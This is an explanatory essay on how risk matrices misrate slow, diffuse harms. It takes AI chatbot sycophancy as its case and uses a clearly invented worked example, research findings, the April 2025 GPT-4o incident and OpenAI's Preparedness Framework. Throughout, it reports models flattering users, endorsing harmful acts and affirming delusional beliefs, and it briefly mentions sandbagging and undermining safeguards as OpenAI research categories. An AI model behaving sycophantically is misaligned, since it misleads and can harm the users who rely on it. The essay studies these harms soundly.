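# Why likelihood and severity matrices misrate slow, diffuse harms such as AI sycophancy

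## Risk registers, risk matrices and sycophancy

A risk matrix is a grid for rating risks. One axis shows how likely a risk is, the other shows how severe its consequences would be, and the cell where the two meet gives the rating. Companies, regulators and armed forces use matrices to decide which risks to deal with first. They usually record the ratings in a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong. A typical entry is a distinct event such as a fire or a data breach.

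AI sycophancy is harder to enter in a risk register. It is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. It probably does little harm in most conversations, but hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and small harms on that scale could add up to a large one. An assessor using the ordinary method can give sycophancy a low rating even if its total harm exceeds that of everything else in the register. The arithmetic of risk matrices is part of the reason. There is still little evidence about chatbots and their users to show whether the low rating is a mistake.

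### What a register holds

*Risk Register*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a register as a central record of current risks. It can be as simple as a spreadsheet with one line for each risk. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST guide by Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), says each line contains a description of the risk, estimates of its likelihood and impact, a rating that combines the two, a priority, a planned response with its cost, and an owner who is accountable for the risk. The organisation may respond by accepting the risk, reducing it, passing part of it to someone else, such as an insurer, or avoiding it.

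Quinn and colleagues object to risk register entries like "I'm worried about floods" because nobody can analyse them. They want each entry to describe a scenario with a cause, the conditions that let it do damage, the things it affects and the result. In their example, a hurricane causes a storm surge, the surge floods a data centre and damages file servers, and the business loses revenue. They also recommend using a single time frame for every likelihood estimate, so that a register doesn't mix chances per month with chances per decade. Sycophancy fits this format awkwardly because its cause is a disposition of the model that is always present, and its result, if there is one, is a great many slightly worse decisions by people who may never notice.

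Organisations keep registers because they have limited money and staff and must rank their risks. The people who run a system also use the register to inform the executives who set budgets. The guide allows organisations to leave out risks with very little exposure, meaning likelihood and impact combined.

### Filling in a matrix

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises, for the oil and gas industry, a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel. The three petroleum and decision researchers divide the work into five steps.

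A team first defines its criteria, which set the size of the grid and the meaning of its colours. Five by five is the most common size, though the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives a usual range of three to eight bands per axis. The bands can be labelled with words ("remote", "catastrophic") or numbers. Digital.govt.nz's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* warns that words need definitions, because "high", "medium" and "low" alone do not tell people enough to assign or understand a rating.

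Next the team names the event. Under the Ministry of Defence's guidance, a matrix applies only to accidents, which have harmful outcomes, and not to hazards, which only have the potential for harm. The team then estimates how likely the event is and how bad it would be, and may use expert judgement, records from similar systems or detailed modelling to do so. Finally, it finds the cell that matches both estimates and reads what the cell contains.

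Cells can hold a colour, a letter, a word or a score. *Risk matrix*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), numbers the bands on each axis from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers, giving scores from 1 to 25. The CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, scores safety risks the same way. The last step is to rank the risks. In the usual traffic-light scheme, as JPT describes it, green means the risk is acceptable, yellow or amber means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means the organisation must act.

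Risk matrices appeal to organisations because they are quick to read and non-specialists understand them. A matrix can also put injury, pollution and financial loss on one page, if the team can express them in a common unit. The Ministry of Defence uses matrices to decide which level of management should review a safety issue, so that senior people see the main risks without having to review many minor ones. Digital.govt.nz advises organisations to use quantitative methods where they have approved ones, and otherwise recommends matrices as a good way to get stakeholders to analyse risks. International standards bodies also recommend matrices, despite the published criticism of them.

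### Ranks, quantities and expected loss

The numbers along the edge of a five-by-five grid are ranks. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why this matters using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order, like school grades or places in a race. On a ratio scale, such as distance, weight or probability, proportions are also meaningful, so four kilograms is twice two kilograms. A severity rank of 4 is worse than a rank of 2, but the ranks don't show how much worse. Krisper points out that people would hesitate to multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", yet multiplying them seems plausible once the words are replaced with numbers.

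The ranks stand in for expected loss, which does lie on a ratio scale. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause, and both JPT and Quinn and colleagues define the size of a risk this way. A firm with a 10% chance of losing $50,000 this year has an expected loss of $5,000. That figure is a long-run average; in any single year the firm loses either $50,000 or nothing.

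For events that happen many times a year, frequency replaces probability, and the loss becomes the average loss per event. A shop that loses $2 to petty theft 3,000 times a year has an expected annual loss of $6,000, which is more than the firm's, even though each theft is too small to warrant attention on its own.

### Sycophancy as a slow, diffuse harm

The idea of AI sycophancy first applied to factual claims. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition, under which a model is sycophantic if it gives answers that match a user's beliefs instead of true ones. For example, a chatbot would be sycophantic if it agreed that Nice is the capital of France because the user seems to think so. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to social sycophancy, the affirmation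 of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot answers that they did what was right for them, it contradicts the user's statement but still validates the user.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a news report on the same research, gives a longer example. A user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" how the relationship worked apart from money. The reply contains no error that a reviewer could look up and no explicit statement that the deception was fine. How much harm it did, if any, depends on what the user did next.

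A harm is diffuse when it reaches very many people but is small for most of them. It is slow when it comes from a continuing condition that does damage over time. Risk managers call this a chronic risk, and they call a distinct event with a start and an end an acute risk. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use sycophancy as one example of harm that may build up without any single clearly harmful event. They imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is kind and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same story, and the user may find other explanations harder to consider.

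This kind of harm is hard to detect because a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no trace comparable to a dangerous answer, which an investigator can copy and inspect. Its causes are also hard to separate. A person who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it, may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Li and colleagues add that anyone measuring such changes must first choose an outcome, a period and a baseline. They present the build-up as a mechanism to investigate and do not assume that repeated AI use is harmful.

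Developers can miss even strong sycophancy before release. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, made it validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Before the release, the company's behavioural tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The only warning came from some expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

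### An invented chatbot service

A worked example shows what can happen when a team rates a diffuse harm and an acute one on the same grid. The service, its register and all the figures are invented.

The team measures severity in healthy life-years, which are years of life in full health. Someone who dies 30 healthy years early loses 30, and someone who spends a year at half of full health loses half of one. The grid has five likelihood bands and five severity bands, and a risk's score is its likelihood rank multiplied by its severity rank. Scores of 1–5 are green, 6–14 amber and 15–25 red.

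| Likelihood per year | Severity 1: under 0.01 life-years | Severity 2: 0.01–1 | Severity 3: 1–100 | Severity 4: 100–10,000 | Severity 5: over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: over 25% | 5 green | 10 amber | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| 4: 5–25% | 4 green | 8 amber | 12 amber | 16 red | 20 red |
| 3: 1–5% | 3 green | 6 amber | 9 amber | 12 amber | 15 red |
| 2: 0.2–1% | 2 green | 4 green | 6 amber | 8 amber | 10 amber |
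| 1: under 0.2% | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 green |

The service has 100 million users, who each ask it for advice in 50 conversations a year. In 2% of these conversations, the model gives a harmful sycophantic answer. Each harmful answer causes the user to lose an average of 0.0002 healthy life-years, or a little under two hours. That average could reflect a small loss every time, or no loss in most cases and a serious loss in a few, for example after a bad medical decision.

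The other entry in the register is an acute incident with a 3% chance of happening in any year. It would take away 5,000 healthy life-years, as much as the deaths of 100 people who each had 50 healthy years left.

Suppose the team follows the guidance and describes sycophancy as a scenario in which a user asks for advice, the model endorses a bad plan, and the user ends up worse off. At least one such conversation is practically certain within the year, so the likelihood rank is 5. The loss from one conversation is far below 0.01 life-years, so the severity rank is 1. The score is 5 × 1 = 5, which is green. The incident, with a likelihood rank of 3 and a severity rank of 4, scores 12, which is amber.

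The expected losses come out in the opposite order. For sycophancy, the yearly figure is

100,000,000 users × 50 conversations × 0.02 × 0.0002 = 20,000 healthy life-years.

For the incident it is

0.03 × 5,000 = 150 healthy life-years.

The risk with the lower score therefore has an expected loss about 133 times as large, assuming that small losses to many people add up in the same way as large losses to a few. Much of this gap comes from the likelihood axis, whose top band starts at 25%. A harm that happens once every three years gets the same rank as one that happens 100 million times a year. A risk with a severity rank of 1 also can't score above 5, however often it happens.

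Under the usual reading of the colours, the company accepts the sycophancy risk as it is and looks for ways to reduce the risk of the incident. If it also applies a cut-off for small exposures, it may remove sycophancy from the register.

We don't yet know whether real sycophancy resembles this example. The user count is the least doubtful part. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in spring 2025, five times the invented service's total. The 2% is much less certain because it depends on what counts as sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, note that researchers have variously measured it as agreement with false claims, endorsement of users' conduct in personal conflicts, support for their political views and failure to question how they frame a problem.

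The health loss assumed for each harmful answer is the least certain figure. Cheng and colleagues found changes in people's judgements and intentions after a single conversation, but converting those changes into healthy life-years requires further assumptions. With the other figures held fixed, sycophancy and the incident would tie if each harmful answer took away about 47 seconds of healthy life instead of nearly two hours. That is a wide margin, but the real average could still be below 47 seconds because some users will ignore the flattery. It could also be above two hours, because the example counts every conversation separately, while Li and colleagues suspect that repetition can make an answer more credible and a pattern harder to leave. Company data might narrow the range. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists, among its open questions for developers, what they have done to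 assess how sycophancy affects the general population's behaviour, decisions and well-being.

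## What is known about the harm sycophancy does

The calculation for the invented service depends on two guesses: the share of advice conversations that contain a harmful sycophantic answer, and how much each such answer harms the user's health. Researchers have measured several quantities close to the first. Their evidence on the second comes mostly from experiments that record people's opinions, moods and intentions, and the longest of these ran for four weeks.

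### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models on three sets of text. The first was 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered in popular Reddit replies or advice columns. The second was 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly and whose readers decided they had. The third was 6,560 statements that mention a potentially harmful act, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Another AI model sorted the models' answers by whether they explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

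The models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum posts. When they took a side on the harmful statements, they endorsed the act 47% of the time on average, but individual models' rates in the study's preprint ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for a DeepSeek model.

The best-known result is that models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, which could mean two different things. Humans endorsed the action in 39% of the advice requests. If the models had done so 49% more often in the ordinary sense, their rate would have been 58%. The preprint's rates for the 11 models run from 77% to 94% and average 87%. The 49% is therefore a gap in percentage points, and the models endorsed users' actions about 2.2 times as often as humans did. (The gap for the advice requests alone is 48 points. The 49 may be an average of the three sets' results, which were 48, 51 and 47.)

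Even the 87% needs careful reading, because it excludes most of the answers. Many replies neither endorsed nor criticised what the user had done, for instance because they dealt only with the practical question. The researchers left these replies, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers, out of the main calculation because human checkers could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. Counting every answer, the preprint's figures give explicit endorsement rates of about 25% for the models and 12% for humans. The models' rate is still twice the human rate, but the gap shrinks from 48 points to 13. GPT-5 endorsed 57% of the harmful acts on which it took a side, but it took a side in only 8% of its answers, so it explicitly endorsed about 4% of the acts.

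None of these percentages is a rate of harm. Some users deserve the endorsement, and the test questions are not a sample of what people ask chatbots. The human answers also reflect the norms of American forum users and columnists. The tests date from March to August 2025, and developers have since released newer models, so a company rating its own service would need to test the model it now offers.

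The most detailed evidence from real conversations comes from Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, meaning the model confirmed a delusional belief or made up information. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, ahead of false precision about things nobody could know.

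That figure mostly excludes everyday flattery, because the researchers' scale rates a model as "mild" if it is merely sycophantic or lets a small factual error pass. Across all three kinds of distortion, moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health, and under 1% on software development, which accounted for some 40% of use. Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, cite another Anthropic analysis that also found sycophancy most often in relationship advice. The invented service's 2% looks plausible beside these figures, but they cover conversations that could do harm, and a real service's rate would depend heavily on what people use it for.

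The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still often confuse moderate and severe cases.

### What one conversation does

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much sycophantic replies changed these ratings.

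| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own past conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were large for a single reply, and neither the tone nor the label changed them significantly. They were smaller in the live chat, where people discussed something they had lived through. Willingness to repair fell by about 10% there, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.75 points. The researchers' closest measure of behaviour was a letter to the other person in the conflict. Half of the participants who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with three quarters of the others.

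The size of these effects depends on what the researchers compared sycophancy with. Cheng and colleagues told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. The sycophantic chatbot was realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at similar rates when given the same conversations, but the critical one was unrealistic, and no company is likely to offer one as its standard product. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as support.

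Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot, which they made by having a second AI model strip validating language from the replies, and they found smaller effects. After one conversation with a chatbot about a personal problem, 592 participants predicted how a talk about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood than those who had used the neutral one (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (d = 0.26). The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. At d = 0.2, a random member of the group with the higher average scores above a random member of the other about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

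In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the same team found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because people can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. But it suggests that some of the effect they found came from the critical chatbot pushing people towards an apology. An assessor estimating the effect of making a model neutral should therefore expect a smaller one than the table shows.

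*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research showing that people seldom notice sycophancy when it happens. They also like it. In the live-chat experiment, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, though they did not choose it for more useful advice. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that looks for this harm in complaints and satisfaction scores will probably miss it, and may even mistake it for success.

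### What weeks of use do

Only one of the longer trials tested sycophancy directly. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise or had already done it, so the trial tested situations where flattery should matter most.

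By the end of the study, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70, d = 0.20). The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so this result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

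The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people, felt about as well understood by them and showed as much intellectual humility as the neutral group. The type of chatbot made no difference to emotional well-being. It is unknown whether the small changes would grow, level off or fade with longer use.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied a related trait in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Warm versions express emotion and claim personal experiences, which isn't the same as agreeing with the user, although a chatbot can easily do both.

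Attachment rose with the model's warmth up to a point. People who used the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in AI companionship in future. The moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and the warmest put people off, so harm does not necessarily rise in proportion to the trait. The researchers placed the typical 2025 model fairly close to the level of warmth with the strongest effects. Repetition also mattered. In a second group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warmth of the version they had used made no difference to their interest in AI companions a month later.

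Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but were increasingly sad to leave it, which they treat as a sign of dependence. They estimated that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. At 100 million users, that ratio would imply over 4 million more people with the pattern. But the pattern is not a diagnosis, and they found no effect of warmth on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact).

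The null result for emotional health has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. That is precise for a psychology experiment, but far too wide to detect the harm in the worked example, where the average user loses 0.0002 healthy life-years a year to sycophancy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one standard deviation of emotional health is worth a tenth of a healthy life-year per year. The interval would then rule out average losses above 0.005 healthy life-years a year, which is 25 times the loss in the example. A trial of this size could therefore find no effect on well-being whether the total harm across 100 million users was large or zero. A sceptic can fairly reply that a harm nobody can detect shouldn't get a high rating only because a tiny estimated loss was multiplied by a large number of users.

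Heavy users may be worse off than the average, but the evidence is harder to interpret because people were not randomly assigned to use a chatbot more or less. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned the mode (text or one of two voices) and the type of topic. Use averaged 5.3 minutes a day but reached nearly 28 for one participant. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

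The heavy use could have caused the loneliness or resulted from it. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions, which leaves only the link between bad outcomes and how much participants chose to use the chatbot. The first version, from March 2025, reported some small differences between text and voice after adjusting for time spent. The trial also lacked a group without a chatbot, and it did not vary sycophancy. It gives an assessor a reason to look at heavy users separately, but no figure for how much harm each extra hour does.

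### Users in serious trouble

Averages can hide a small number of people who are seriously harmed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

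ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time, according to Sharma and colleagues. With that many users, the estimates come to 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with suicidal indicators and 1.2 million with signs of strong attachment. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once. The figures also cover a single week. Someone whose crisis lasts a fortnight appears in only two weekly counts, so the total over a year must be higher, but nobody can work out how much higher from the published data.

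OpenAI warns that small changes in method can change such low percentages a lot. Its system has to allow some false alarms to catch most real cases. If it wrongly flagged 4 in every 10,000 users as showing signs of psychosis or mania, those false alarms would account for 320,000 of the 560,000. The system could also miss real cases, since people in trouble don't always tell a chatbot.

The signs describe the user's condition, not the quality of the answer. OpenAI tested answer quality on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental-health conversations, and reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. The wanted behaviour includes not affirming delusional beliefs, since affirming them is the form of sycophancy most likely to do serious damage. The company chose the conversations because models tend to fail on them, so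 the remaining 8% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians who judged answers for OpenAI agreed with each other about whether an answer was good 71% to 77% of the time.

An assessor of sycophancy may be dealing with two harms under one name, a slight one spread over most users and a grave one concentrated in a few. Cheng and colleagues found that personality, age and familiarity with AI did little to change how strongly a sycophantic reply affected people, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no concentration of effects among people with weak social ties. In real conversations, however, Sharma and colleagues found that distortion was more common where users were vulnerable, strongly attached to the chatbot or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

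### From prevalence to harm caused

OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is a prevalence, the number of people who have a condition whatever its cause, so it should not be entered in the register as the number of people harmed. As the company points out, mental illness and distress exist in every society, and any product with 800 million users will have many who are ill. The harm that ChatGPT causes is the difference between how those users fare with it and how they would have fared without it.

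Suppose 560,000 of a chatbot's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If 550,000 of its users would have shown them without the chatbot, it has caused a net 10,000 cases. If 600,000 would have shown them, it has prevented a net 40,000. The published percentage would be the same in both cases. It also misses any worsening of an existing illness, because someone whose delusion deepens after weeks of agreement counts once with or without the chatbot.

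Comparing ChatGPT users with people who don't use chatbots would not settle the question, because the two groups differ in other ways. Ibrahim and colleagues mention surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but say the direction of the link is unclear. A randomised trial avoids this problem, but it would have to be very large to study a condition that appears in 7 of every 10,000 users. With 1,000 people in each group, we would expect less than one case per group.

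Transcripts come somewhat closer to showing a cause, because they record what the model did. In 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user's view of reality had actually become distorted, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that the model had validated. In a further 0.018%, users had taken steps that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent messages drafted by the AI and later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

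The researchers think these rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But the rates may also overstate the harm. A user who arrives with a conspiracy theory might have acted on it anyway, and most of the patterns the researchers found involved users who actively sought validation and built on it. The researchers counted conversations rather than people, so one person who returns to the same delusion 40 times can add 40 to the total.

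OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court has combined mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that lawyers plan to file more. Evidence from those cases may eventually show how particular conversations contributed to deaths or breakdowns. For now the claims are allegations, and even a proven case would show that the harm happens but not how often.

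### What people gain from supportive answers

A fair estimate of the harm would subtract the benefits of supportive answers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9.5% of the discussions raised serious concerns, for example that constant validation encouraged people to cut off relationships, and about 10% were positive. Some users said validation helped people with depression or trauma. People who post about sycophancy are not typical users, so the similar percentages are weak evidence of the balance among all users, but they do show that some people value behaviour that others report as harmful.

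Experiments confirm that people do feel comforted, at least for a while. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people rated a sycophantic chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making them feel validated and recognised (d = 0.73). Both effects were much larger than any of the harms in their three-week trial. Throughout the trial, participants felt better after sycophantic conversations than after neutral ones, but the benefit did not extend to general well-being. Kirk and colleagues found that conversations with warm versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect shrank over the month and did not show up in their health scores either.

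Longer-lasting benefits are possible. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness. Average loneliness also fell slightly in their own trial, but they can't say why because every group used a chatbot. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, describes the companions intensifying users' existing emotional states, with good results for some and bad for others. If that holds more widely, an average effect near zero could hide large gains and large losses.

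A model could in principle be warm without being sycophantic, just as a good friend can disagree kindly, but the two seem hard to separate in practice. Research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* found that models trained to be warm became more sycophantic and less reliable. A company that reduces sycophancy may therefore also lose some of the comfort its model gives users, and an assessor who counts only the harm will overstate what the change achieves.

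### What an assessor can fill in

The table lists the inputs a rating needs and the evidence for each. "Measured" means someone has published a figure, though it may not apply to another service or a newer model.

| Input | Status | Best available figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Measured | Over 800 million a week for ChatGPT in late 2025 | Says nothing about how many ask for advice |
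| Advice conversations per user per year | Guessed | 50 in the worked example | Companies could count these, but the figure here is invented |
| Share of advice answers that endorse the user | Measured on test questions | 25% of all answers, or 87% of those that take a side | 2025 models; endorsement may be deserved |
| Share of real conversations that could seriously distort a user's view of reality | Measured | 0.076% for Claude | One week, one company, rated by an AI model |
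| Effect of one conversation on judgement | Measured | 0.5 to 2 points on seven-point scales | Comparison with a critical chatbot; stated intentions |
| Effect of one conversation on later behaviour | Missing | None | Nobody followed participants into their real conflicts |
| Effect of several weeks' use | Measured | Social satisfaction down by 0.19 points out of 7; no detected change in well-being | Small harms may escape detection |
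| Effect of months or years of use | Missing | None | The longest trial lasted four weeks |
| Users showing signs of a crisis | Estimated by the company | 0.07% to 0.15% a week, depending on the sign | False alarms, missed cases and overlap |
| Share of those crises that chatbots cause or worsen | Missing | None | No comparison with the same users without a chatbot |
| Benefits of supportive answers | Partly measured | Better mood and a stronger sense of support | Lasting benefits unknown |
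| Healthy life-years lost per harmful answer | Guessed | 0.0002 in the worked example | No study measures it |

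## Which harms developers' frameworks and AI laws admit

Even with a good figure for every input, an assessor would still have to get sycophancy onto the list of harms to be rated. AI developers keep separate frameworks for their worst risks, and a harm must meet certain conditions before a developer sets a threshold for it or plans to hold back a model because of it. Laws on advanced AI set their own conditions. Many of these conditions fit a large, sudden event much better than a slow, diffuse harm, which can be excluded before anyone rates it.

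### OpenAI's five criteria

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out how the company prepares for AI capabilities that could cause "severe harm". A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI watches three "Tracked Categories" most closely: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

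Before release, OpenAI tests new frontier models for the capabilities it tracks. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any category, the company cannot release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the company also needs safeguards during development. A group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's top management decides.

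OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category only if its risk meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta. The table applies these criteria to sycophancy.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does sycophancy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Partly: flattery can lead to bad decisions, but nobody has traced a path to thousands of deaths |
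| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | No: existing tests count endorsements, and nobody knows how much harm each one does |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the severe-harm threshold | Depends on how the assessor counts |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could bring about at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably: flattery is old, but personal flattery for hundreds of millions of people is not |
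| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Probably not |

Whether sycophancy counts as severe depends on the size of the service and the form the harm takes. In the worked example, 100 million users lose 20,000 healthy life-years a year to sycophancy, as much as if 400 people had died with 50 healthy years left each. That is below the "thousands" of deaths in OpenAI's definition. At the same rates, 800 million users would lose 160,000 life-years, equivalent to 3,200 such deaths. The definition has no time limit and does not require the deaths to happen together, so a harm that actually killed 3,200 people a year, rather than causing an equivalent loss of healthy life, could qualify even if they died one at a time.

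But the definition counts deaths and grave injuries, not life-years. If the same 160,000 life-years were lost a couple of hours at a time through 800 million bad answers, nobody would have died or suffered a grave injury, so sycophancy would not meet that threshold. It would also miss the economic threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. At an illustrative $100,000 per healthy life-year, the loss comes to only $16 billion a year, and OpenAI might not count lost health as economic damage at all.

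OpenAI's last criterion is the hardest for sycophancy to meet. The harms of sycophancy are not "immediately felt", so they would have to qualify as irremediable. A company can retrain or withdraw a flattering model within days, which suggests that the problem has a remedy, but it can't repair a user's marriage or reverse the effects of stopping a treatment too soon. Whether sycophancy qualifies therefore depends largely on whether a remedy has to fix the model or undo the harm. OpenAI's wording is about the outcome, which favours the second reading, but the company would still need evidence that the total harm became severe before anyone could stop it.

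Slow onset alone does not rule a risk out. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because it could cause a "hard-to-track" acceleration that might be impossible to reverse. Someone could make a similar argument about a gradual loss of judgement across a population, but it would lack evidence, because the trials of chatbot use lasted four weeks at most and found no change in general well-being.

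Sycophancy also fits the framework poorly because it is something models tend to do, and the framework mostly concerns what they are able to do. However, OpenAI also has Research Categories for risks that don't yet meet the five criteria, and two of them, deliberate underperformance on tests and undermining safeguards, cover a model's "propensity" as well as its ability. For its Research Categories, the company works on describing how harm could arise and on better ways to measure it. Sycophancy needs the same work, but OpenAI did not include it in these categories.

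### The removal of persuasion

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, a category closer to sycophancy. The category's Critical threshold, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their interests or outlook.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that the risks did not fit the framework's criteria, which include a definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead assigns them to the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), to restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.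 OpenAI also said it would keep studying its models' persuasive and "relational" capabilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) described the change in *Fortune* as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion and that other teams at OpenAI can handle its milder forms. But he argues that no social response could cope with a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their beliefs, even if people had prepared for it. He also argues that a company needs to track risks "long before they become problems", because that is the purpose of a preparedness framework. He cites an answer from OpenAI's o3 model in favour of restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category, although a chatbot's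 agreement with a sceptical user is weak evidence.

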